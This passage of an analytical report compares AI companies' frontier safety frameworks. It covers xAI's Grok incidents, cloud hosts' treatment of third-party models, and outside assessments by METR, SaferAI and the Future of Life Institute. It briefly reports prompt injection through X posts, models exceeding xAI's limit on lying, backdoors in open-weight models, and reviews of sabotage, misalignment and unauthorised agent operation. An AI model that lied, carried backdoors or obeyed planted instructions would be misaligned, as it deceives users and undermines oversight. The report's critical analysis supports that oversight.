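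xAI relied on the same refusal policy to prevent cyberattacks, so its failure with images is a reason to doubt that protection as well. The doubt is limited, because xAI may train its image tools differently from its text models, which refused nearly all plainly criminal requests in the company's own tests.

### What regulators have done

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok soon after the scandal broke. The main investigations and state lawsuits were still unresolved in early December 2026.

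| Authority | Started | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | 12 January 2026 | Whether X protected people from illegal content | Open, no findings |
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Open, no decision |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November 2026 | Whether the companies misled consumers about safeguards | Lawsuits filed |
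| New Mexico | 1 December 2026 | Sexual images of state residents, including children | Lawsuit filed |

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In serious cases it can also ask a court to have internet providers block a site. In October, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, after X closed a gap in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. This should speed up the rest of the investigation.

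According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, however, Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the law doesn't cover images generated that way. Virginia alleges that users turned to this service after X tightened its rules.

The European Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X sent it a risk assessment of Grok's functions before launching them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that one report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle argues that platforms shouldn't be free to leave out of these reports any service they have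 built into their own.

The American lawsuits depend partly on what the companies told the public. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. New Mexico is suing Musk personally as well as xAI, X and SpaceX, and accuses the companies of ignoring years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has tested these claims, and Rankin notes that Virginia and Oregon rely heavily on news outlets' investigations.

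### The coding tool that uploaded users' files

In July 2026, users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, could upload the entire directory they ran it in to the company's cloud storage. One user who ran it in a home directory reported that it uploaded photos, documents, a password database and the keys used to log in to other computers.

xAI responded within days. It explained that the early version kept most users' data by default, and said it had respected the choice of anyone who turned uploading off. It disabled this default from 12 July, and Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded. xAI then published the tool's source code, in which Willison found remnants of the upload feature, apparently disabled. But the company released the code without its development history, and Willison had seen no official explanation of why the tool uploaded whole directories.

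This failure should have been easier to prevent than the antisemitic posts, because xAI's engineers had written the upload feature themselves, whereas a model's behaviour can surprise its developers. An ordinary privacy review could have caught the problem.

The June 2026 framework had come into force less than two weeks earlier. In it, xAI promised to keep managing systemic risks from its models after release, but a breach of privacy isn't normally a systemic risk. The framework's security goal is to protect xAI's models from theft, and it doesn't cover customers' files. A thief who got into the storage holding those files could still have collected the login details for many other systems.

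### Safety staff

xAI's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from press reports. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. If the staffing figure is right, it may explain why xAI was often quick to correct an individual fault but slow to prevent the next one. xAI is not known to have published a figure for the team since SpaceX acquired the company, so it is unclear whether the merger has brought more staff.

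Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in June 2026 that a former engineer is suing xAI. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, names the engineer as Devin Kim, who left in September 2025. Kim claims to have complained repeatedly that xAI wasn't prioritizing safety, and to have worried that Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, also testified about Grok's risks to the New York City Council in October 2026.

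These are one side's allegations, but they concern a severe risk. In August 2025, a month before Kim left, xAI said in the framework that employees could report breaches anonymously, and it promised to protect them from retaliation. If Kim's complaints were about such breaches and led to the dismissal, xAI broke that promise.

### Whether public monitoring finds risks sooner

In the August and December 2025 versions of its framework, xAI presented Grok's public activity on X as a safety measure. People can see and criticise what Grok posts there, and xAI wrote that it watches these exchanges and responds rapidly. It called this an "accelerant" for identifying and reducing risks.

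Public use exposed some of Grok's faults quickly. Its praise of Hitler was obvious, and users noticed the searches for Musk's opinions within about a day of Grok 4's release. xAI corrected the searches in less than a week. A company that offers its chatbot only in private conversations might have taken longer to learn of either problem.

But finding a problem sooner helps only if the company acts on it. A news report described Grok undressing women seven months before xAI gave its image tools to everyone. Rehberger reported the prompt injection flaws directly to xAI, which closed the reports. Putting Grok on X also created some of the danger, because strangers could plant instructions in posts the model would read, and could ask it to alter other people's photos in public replies.

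Public monitoring is least useful for the severe risks in the framework, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon would ask in a private conversation. xAI acknowledged part of this in August 2025, when it wrote that reports from other people are less useful for AI than for social media because most AI use is private. Monitoring also usually works only after a model has done something wrong. xAI could apologise for an offensive post and change the prompt the same week, but it couldn't undo an attack with a pathogen. For such risks it depends on automated filters and on tests before release, so the six weeks without published test results for Grok 4 are more relevant to its framework than the posts about Hitler.

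## Whether cloud companies' frameworks cover the models they host

Businesses can also buy Grok from Microsoft, which sells it on Azure alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Microsoft and Amazon both have thresholds for dangerous abilities, but these were written for models the companies develop themselves. Other developers built most of the strongest models the two companies sell, so the frameworks leave out much of the risk in their AI business. Both companies still do some testing of these models, and Microsoft publicly warned customers that Grok 4 was less safe than others it had tested.

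### How companies distribute other developers' models

A cloud company can run another developer's model on its own computers and sell access to it. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, for example, Amazon's machines run the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* list eleven outside developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Customers once had to enable each model separately. According to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, they now have automatic access to the models that Amazon runs in their region, and an employer that wants to block one has to set its own restrictions.

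Microsoft's equivalent is Foundry, previously called Azure AI Foundry. Microsoft told investors that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model there, and that 5,000 had used open-source models.

Many models in these catalogues are open-weight. The cloud company may run such a model itself, or a customer may load a copy onto rented machines and decide which filters to use. Nvidia packages other developers' models for customers to run on their own hardware. Once a customer has installed one, Nvidia normally can't see the requests or switch the model off.

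### What the scope clauses cover

| Framework | Models the company builds | Others' models that it modifies | Others' models that it sells or uses in its products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, if frontier AI laws cover them | Only after substantial fine-tuning by Microsoft | Probably not |
| Amazon | Yes, if they are frontier models | Not stated | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

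Amazon's framework is the clearest of the three about which models it covers. Its central promise applies to "frontier AI models developed by Amazon", and Amazon repeats this limit throughout the document. Even if a Claude model on Bedrock crossed all three of Amazon's thresholds, the framework would not require Amazon to test it, tell senior leaders or stop selling it. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also covers only the Nova models, although it describes Amazon as both a developer and a deployer of AI.

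Microsoft's framework is harder to interpret. It promises to screen "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements" under the relevant laws. On its own, this would include the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the next sentence adds models from other developers that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned, which would hardly be necessary if they were all covered already. An appendix also describes the framework as one that "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", meaning models that Microsoft builds. The first version was vaguer. It covered any model that Microsoft expected to have frontier capabilities, without specifying who had built it.

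If Microsoft fine-tunes another developer's model heavily enough, the full procedure applies to the modified model. The framework doesn't require Microsoft to assess the original, however, so the original could stay on sale alongside the modified version. The clause covers only fine-tuning by Microsoft, so a customer's fine-tuning doesn't bring a model into scope.

Nvidia could easily give a packaged model one of its risk ratings, but it is not known to have published a rating for another developer's model.

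Microsoft does have some rules for the models it hosts. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a new version of its general standard for AI, which covers models, the platforms that offer them and the applications built on them. For the first time, the standard has a chapter on Microsoft's duties as a deployer. The chapter concerns other companies' applications, so it isn't obvious how it applies to a model in the Foundry catalogue. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. These reviews can catch many problems, but the general standard doesn't commit Microsoft to withholding a hosted model that reaches one of the framework's thresholds.

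### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has had a closer arrangement for OpenAI's models. In a statement for the Bletchley summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures the two companies had set up in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in further products. Their teams documented the risks, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product built on a model, because it could add filters at that stage and measure how well they worked.

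This was better than Microsoft's current framework in one respect, because the host and the developer applied the same thresholds to the same model, and the host took part before the model went on sale. But the companies are not known to have published the thresholds or the board's decisions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board ever held a model back.

It is unclear whether the board still meets. Microsoft's 2026 framework doesn't mention it, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI is known to have announced that the board has closed. The board was set up for OpenAI's models, and Microsoft has no known equivalent with xAI or Anthropic.

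### Grok on Azure

Microsoft started selling Grok 3 in May 2025, in time for its annual developer conference, according to The Verge's *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. It was more careful with Grok 4, which xAI released the same week the chatbot posted praise of Hitler. Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team attacked the model throughout July, and that an unnamed source called some early results "very ugly". Microsoft planned to give Grok 4 to selected customers first, whereas it usually offers new OpenAI models as soon as they come out.

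Grok 4 became available to everyone on Azure in September, after the private preview, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. Microsoft's announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, said that the company had worked with xAI on safety for a month and had its content filter on by default. It also warned that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model".

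*Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft's model card for Azure customers, reports that Grok 4 was "less aligned" in tests than the other models Microsoft had evaluated and offered in the same way. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and did worse on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft added that its filter might not cover every kind of harm and advised customers to run their own tests before using the model in a product.

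This is unusually candid for a seller, and Microsoft had also waited more than two months after xAI's release. But it left much of the remaining work to its customers. A bank can test whether Grok insults people who ask about a loan, but it can't do anything about another Azure user who wants help with a pathogen. Microsoft referred customers to xAI's model card for more on how the model had been evaluated, and that card included the high virology score. If Microsoft had built a model with that score, its framework would probably have led it to rate the model's usefulness for biological weapons, but no such rating for Grok 4 is known.

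By then Foundry also offered Grok Code Fast 1 and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. Both had exceeded xAI's own limit on lying. Microsoft recommended the Grok 4 Fast model for tasks such as summarising documents, where a reader may not notice a false statement. Its announcement didn't mention that the model had exceeded the limit.

### DeepSeek on Azure and Bedrock

The Verge reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had engineers test R1, an open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, and put it on Azure unusually quickly. Amazon sells DeepSeek's models on Bedrock. Neither company is known to have published results on how much these models could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

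A host's tests matter more for DeepSeek's models than for OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because DeepSeek has promised less. It didn't sign the Seoul commitments, and METR's March 2025 list of twelve frameworks didn't include one from DeepSeek. If Microsoft or Amazon relies on DeepSeek to handle severe risks, customers have no published rule for when DeepSeek would consider a model too dangerous to release.

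Microsoft's red team has also studied ways to detect backdoors in open-weight models, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Detecting them is useful when the host didn't see how a developer trained a model, but a model without a backdoor may still give an attacker a lot of help.

### Claude on Bedrock and Azure

Anthropic requires the companies hosting its newest models to apply certain conditions. In June 2026, Yun (2026) announced for Amazon that Claude Fable 5 was available on Bedrock. According to Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, customers could use the model only if they agreed to share their requests and its answers with Anthropic, which could keep them for 30 days and have people review them. Anthropic said the purpose was to catch new kinds of attacks and jailbreaks.

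Fable 5 was on sale for only three days. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic asked Amazon to remove access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every user, citing a US export control directive. Older Claude models stayed available. The episode is good evidence that a host can withdraw a model quickly, but Amazon acted at the request of a developer under government orders, and Amazon's own framework is not known to have played a part.

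The day before Fable 5 returned, Amazon's cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the company's red team had helped Anthropic improve the model's safeguards. The safeguards were mainly meant to stop attackers from using the model for "deep vulnerability research". When one is triggered, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. Herzog believed that the model with these safeguards gave attackers no significant new abilities, but published no test scores.

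Judging by Herzog's account, Fable 5 without its safeguards may be near or above Amazon's own threshold for cyberattacks. If Amazon had built the model, its evaluators would have had to determine whether it reached that threshold. To its credit, Amazon seems to have done part of this work voluntarily, but it could do less for the next model without breaking a promise.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. AWS (2026) says that Anthropic has made it a "Covered Model", with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever it is sold. IT Brief Australia reports that Amazon may keep requests and answers for up to 30 days and that its staff can now review them. Anthropic's conditions therefore give Amazon a monitoring duty that Amazon's framework does not include.

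Microsoft also sells Claude on Foundry, where the number of customers using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models doubled in one quarter. Microsoft published its own safety results for Grok 4 but is not known to have done so for Claude.

### The case for leaving it to the developer

The developer knows a model best. It can test the model during training and without safeguards, check what was in the training data, and retrain the model if something is wrong. A host often receives a finished product. Repeating tests at every host would also be wasteful, especially tests for biological weapons risk, where a good study needs scarce experts and many participants. Amazon can reasonably rely on Anthropic's results if they are thorough and Amazon has read them.

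This argument assumes that the developer has done the safety work. xAI published nothing about Grok 4's dangerous abilities for six weeks after its release, and DeepSeek has no known framework. A host has little to rely on in such cases. Anthropic, however, publishes detailed tests and imposes its own conditions. Microsoft and Amazon leave all hosted models out of their frameworks, which therefore don't distinguish between careful and careless developers.

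The developer may also be unable to see how its model is used after release. In October 2025, Amazon wrote that Bedrock "does not store or review customer prompts" and never shares them with the companies whose models it offers. Under those terms, Anthropic might have no way to notice somebody using Claude on Bedrock to plan an attack, even if it knew exactly what Claude was capable of.

### What a host can do

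A host can put filters around a model, monitor how people use it and close accounts. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes how criminals found customers' login details on public websites and used them to get into AI services. They altered what the services would do and resold access with instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft cut off their access, strengthened its safeguards and got a court order to seize a website the group relied on. A developer whose model runs on someone else's cloud would struggle to do most of this.

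Hosts also use contracts to limit what customers can do with models. Microsoft's customers must accept a code of conduct, and only approved customers can fully adjust the safety filters on its Azure OpenAI service. ConductAtlas quotes an Amazon term that forbids customers to disable safety filters in Bedrock or the models it offers. AWS says Bedrock may also use automated systems to detect breaches of Amazon's rules or the model developer's.

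These powers have limits. The criminals in Microsoft's case used real customers' accounts, so checking customers' identities would not have stopped them. Filters can also miss dangerous requests, particularly if the host designed them to catch violence and sexual content rather than subtle questions about laboratory methods.

Privacy is the most serious difficulty. An automated filter can check a request without keeping it, but it may miss an attack spread over a hundred innocent-looking questions. To detect that, somebody has to store the requests and review them together. Securosis objected that Amazon had broken its promise of neutrality by sharing Fable 5 customers' data with Anthropic, and that it had given companies no time to prepare. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want that promise kept. Having the host do the review, as Amazon now does for Fable 5.1, is a sensible compromise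 because customers already trust the host with their data.

### Open-weight models

Both arguments are weakest for open-weight models, because neither the developer nor the host controls downloaded copies. In 2023, for example, Microsoft turned its content filter on by default for Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models that it hosted. This protected against misuse on Azure but not elsewhere.

Removing a model from a catalogue may not keep it off the host's own computers. If Amazon stopped selling a DeepSeek model on Bedrock, a customer could rent ordinary servers from Amazon and load the same weights onto them. Amazon would then find it much harder to know which model was running. It could forbid running the model in its contracts and act on reports of violations, but routinely searching customers' servers would be far more intrusive than filtering on Bedrock.

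Hosting an open-weight model can add risk even though anyone can download it. The largest models need expensive hardware and some skill to run, and a service like Bedrock removes both obstacles. A host also makes a model easier to find and may make it look safer than it is. These effects are probably small for a well-funded criminal group but larger for an amateur.

Microsoft also rates its own models against a moving baseline of existing tools, which includes open-weight models. Some of these are in Microsoft's catalogue, and its framework doesn't require it to assess them. Microsoft could therefore help spread a dangerous model and later use that model's availability to justify a lower risk rating for one of its own.

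A host could avoid much of this without repeating every developer's tests. Before adding a model to its catalogue, it could ask for the developer's results on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, compare them with its own thresholds, and run tests itself only if the results were missing or worrying. For an open-weight model, the results would have to come from tests with the safeguards removed, because some users will remove them.

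## How outside assessors compare these frameworks with those of the leading three

Assessors generally rate the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI above those of the companies covered here. Google DeepMind's lead is much smaller, and in the most detailed scoring study Microsoft and Amazon came within two percentage points of its score. Every framework in that study scored poorly, and the best earned only about a third of the possible marks.

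### What the leading three now promise

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

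Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Otherwise it would only "strongly consider" pausing. This includes an even race against a careless rival, which is arguably the most dangerous case.

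The earlier promise was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

Anthropic sets four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
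- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically speeding up research, especially AI research

Anthropic counts the last threshold as met if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Unlike Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks, the policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, though Anthropic deals with some legal requirements in other documents.

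OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger. In version 2, which METR compared in December 2025, a model at the "high" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level needs them even during development. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if competitors don't take similar precautions, and that its leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group.

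Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers more risks than most such frameworks. Version 3.0 includes manipulation and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) as well as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The institute's reviewers criticised the company for not making clear who can halt a model, and one judged that the company had effectively abandoned its earlier promise to pause.

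### The frameworks side by side

The two tables use the 2026 versions for Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft, and the versions in METR's December 2025 comparison for the others.

| Company | Risks covered | Thresholds | Security of weights | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Four, mostly in words | Keeps or improves current protections; researches stronger ones | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations |
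| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Two levels, in words | Controls during development from the high level | Release and development |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Critical capability levels", in words | Security levels based on work by RAND, a think tank | Release and development, though assessors disagree |
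| xAI | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | None published since June 2026 | A goal that includes state-backed attackers | Proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy; tracks two more | Four levels for three abilities | Stricter at higher ratings | Release and development |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | One for each ability | Promised, with no attacker specified | Release only |
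| Nvidia | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, discrimination | Product risk categories only | Promised | Can pause, but names no trigger |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code | None for capabilities | Promised | No launch if a model is significantly worse than earlier ones |

| Company | Who decides | Outside review | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
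| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a separate trust | METR has reviewed parts of its risk reports; yearly check of procedures promised | Risk reports every three to six months, and reports on individual models |
| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by a safety group | Outside testing of models | Reports on individual models |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Outside testing of models | Model cards, somewhat less detailed |
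| xAI | Unclear in early June 2026 | Outside tests, mostly unpublished | Model cards |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance | Optional | None known for its own models |
| Amazon | Senior leaders, including the one responsible for the model | METR on AI research, Nemesys on CBRN weapons | Reports on two Nova models |
| Nvidia | A committee, for the highest category | None known | No known risk ratings for its frontier-scale models |
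| Cohere | Chief scientist | An outside firm tests security | Benchmarks for problems such as bias |

### METR's count of common elements

METR checked each of the twelve published frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and a timetable for tests. It recorded whether each element was present and quoted the relevant passages, but gave no scores.

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have all nine elements that METR looked for. Amazon's has eight, Magic's seven, xAI's six, Nvidia's five and Cohere's four. METR did not find conditions for halting development in xAI's framework, nor commitments to elicit a model's full abilities or to test at set times.

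This method is good at finding missing parts, but it can't distinguish a detailed commitment from a vague one, so Microsoft gets the same result as Anthropic.

### The scored study of twelve frameworks

The researchers behind *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, who did the work at SaferAI, tried to measure that difference. They scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups:

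- **Identification:** how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Analysis:** how much risk it accepts, and which measurements trigger a response.
- **Treatment:** which safeguards it uses and how it checks them.
- **Governance:** who decides, who checks the decisions and what the company discloses.

Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. For example, a company can score on risk tolerance by naming the largest number of deaths or amount of economic damage it would accept. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

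The table below adds METR's count and the grades from the Future of Life Institute's index.

| Company | METR: elements out of 9 | SaferAI: overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Future of Life Institute: overall | Its grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | C | C+ |
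| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | – | – |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | – | – |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | F | D |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | – | – |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | – | – |
| Mistral | No framework | – | – | – | – | – | F | F |

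Anthropic and OpenAI scored well ahead of the others, but there is no clear leading three. Microsoft scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on treatment and much higher on governance. xAI matched Anthropic on analysis, partly because it had published numerical criteria that it has since dropped. On treatment, xAI had the lowest score of all twelve companies.

The researchers judged the frameworks by the standards of older high-risk industries, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap was widest for governance, where copying the best practices would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could close much of that gap without new science, since seven of the twelve, for instance, scored zero for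 internal audit.

Other weaknesses were almost universal. No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. A framework might therefore describe tests for biological weapons in detail but have no procedure for noticing a new kind of danger.

The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. This makes G42's result less independent than the others, though the company may have scored well because it took good advice.

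The scores are also somewhat old. The researchers scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company weakened its promise to pause, and xAI's framework from before the June 2026 rewrite.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades company behaviour as well as frameworks. For its July 2026 index, seven experts considered 37 indicators in six areas, including safety tests, current harms and protection for whistleblowers. They used public evidence up to 3 June and a survey of the companies. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the survey. Mistral didn't answer it either.

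The experts graded each area against fixed standards, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+, so in this index too the best company does poorly in absolute terms. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its tests, including a lack of data on AI research, and found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision.

xAI's D for its framework was only slightly better than the D- that two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, received with no framework at all. xAI's June 2026 rewrite came too late for the index.

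The index is less transparent than SaferAI's study. Its experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, whereas SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores. The institute also didn't grade Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia or Cohere, so the index can't show how most of the lighter frameworks compare.

One of its findings is unexpectedly favourable to Amazon. It reports that none of the graded companies ran an uplift study on the flagship models it considered. Amazon had commissioned its large study of Nova 2.0 Lite, which wasn't its strongest model.

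### What a score for a text leaves out

SaferAI's researchers scored what companies wrote, not whether the rules were wise or followed. A company can score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. It can also score well for promising an outside audit, even if it later chooses a weak auditor.

Microsoft and Amazon tied at 18%, although only Amazon has published results from testing its own models under its framework. The study deliberately excluded such reports, partly so that companies that publish a lot wouldn't have an unfair advantage. This makes the comparison of the frameworks' texts fairer but hides one of the most important differences between the two companies.

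A company can also break a rule that earned it marks. xAI did this when it released a coding model that exceeded its limit on lying. The researchers instead cite the release of Grok 4 without a model card, which they call a broken commitment. This is too harsh, since xAI's draft made no firm promise to publish results for that model.

Promises to secure model weights may also be a poor guide to practice. METR found such promises in eleven of the twelve frameworks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did worst on this subject. Secrecy may partly explain this, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences.

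A company's practice can also be better than its written framework, in ways that a score of the text would not predict. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but by 30 November it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

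### Where assessors disagree

Whether Google DeepMind or Meta ranks higher depends on the method. SaferAI's researchers put Meta ahead by 21% to 20%, because Meta explains more fully how its models could cause a catastrophe and how it will monitor them after release. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. These results are compatible, since a company can do good safety work but describe its future obligations vaguely.

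The disagreement about whether Google DeepMind would halt development is harder to resolve. METR counts the company among those with conditions for doing so, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewer thought its pause commitments were effectively void. METR checked whether a condition existed, and the reviewer considered how much it still bound the company. The reviewer's question is more useful for predicting what Google DeepMind would do with a dangerous model, but the answer depends more on personal judgement.

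xAI divides assessors in a similar way. SaferAI's researchers gave it credit for describing how an attack might unfold, a subject on which only Meta scored higher. The institute's reviewers acknowledged this work too, but gave more weight to the lack of a clear decision-maker.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can learn more by checking a company's reasoning about a particular model. Anthropic has let METR do this several times in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

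In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report, but other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model.

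Scoring a framework can't reveal this kind of error. Anthropic had followed its policy by publishing a risk report, but the report's argument was weak.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

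METR had far more access to non-public data when reviewing the part on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the day before the filing, Anthropic had published a report saying that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. The timing doesn't prove that METR influenced Anthropic's decision, but the public could compare that decision with an independent opinion.

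METR's independence is disputed. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat its reviews as formal audits. Still, METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, which is more than most of the companies covered here have allowed anyone to do.

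### Whether the other companies have accepted similar scrutiny

In early 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside AI companies could start operating without permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. These companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. None of the nine companies is known to have accepted a comparable review, but participants could leave without METR revealing it, so another company may have started and withdrawn.

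Amazon has come closest, by letting METR review its tests in one of its framework's three risk areas.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI as a signatory of a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI that includes internal and external audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts six signatories in September. Nvidia attended the White House meeting and was probably one of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's own arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Neither xAI nor Nvidia is known to have let in such evaluators or published an external audit by early December.

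## Whether lighter frameworks are proportionate or minimal

A company can score badly in these assessments and still have a framework that suits its models. SaferAI used the same 65 criteria for every company, whether it sold a leading model to the public or a less capable one to banks. A lighter framework might be proportionate to a lower risk, or it might be the least the company could publish without openly breaking its Seoul commitments.

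### The case for lighter duties

Proportionality is an ordinary principle of risk management, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). For AI developers, the argument has three premises:

- The danger from a model depends on what it can do and how many people can use it.
- A model that trails the leaders adds little danger, because attackers can already use something better.
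- Tests and safeguards take up a larger share of a small company's budget.

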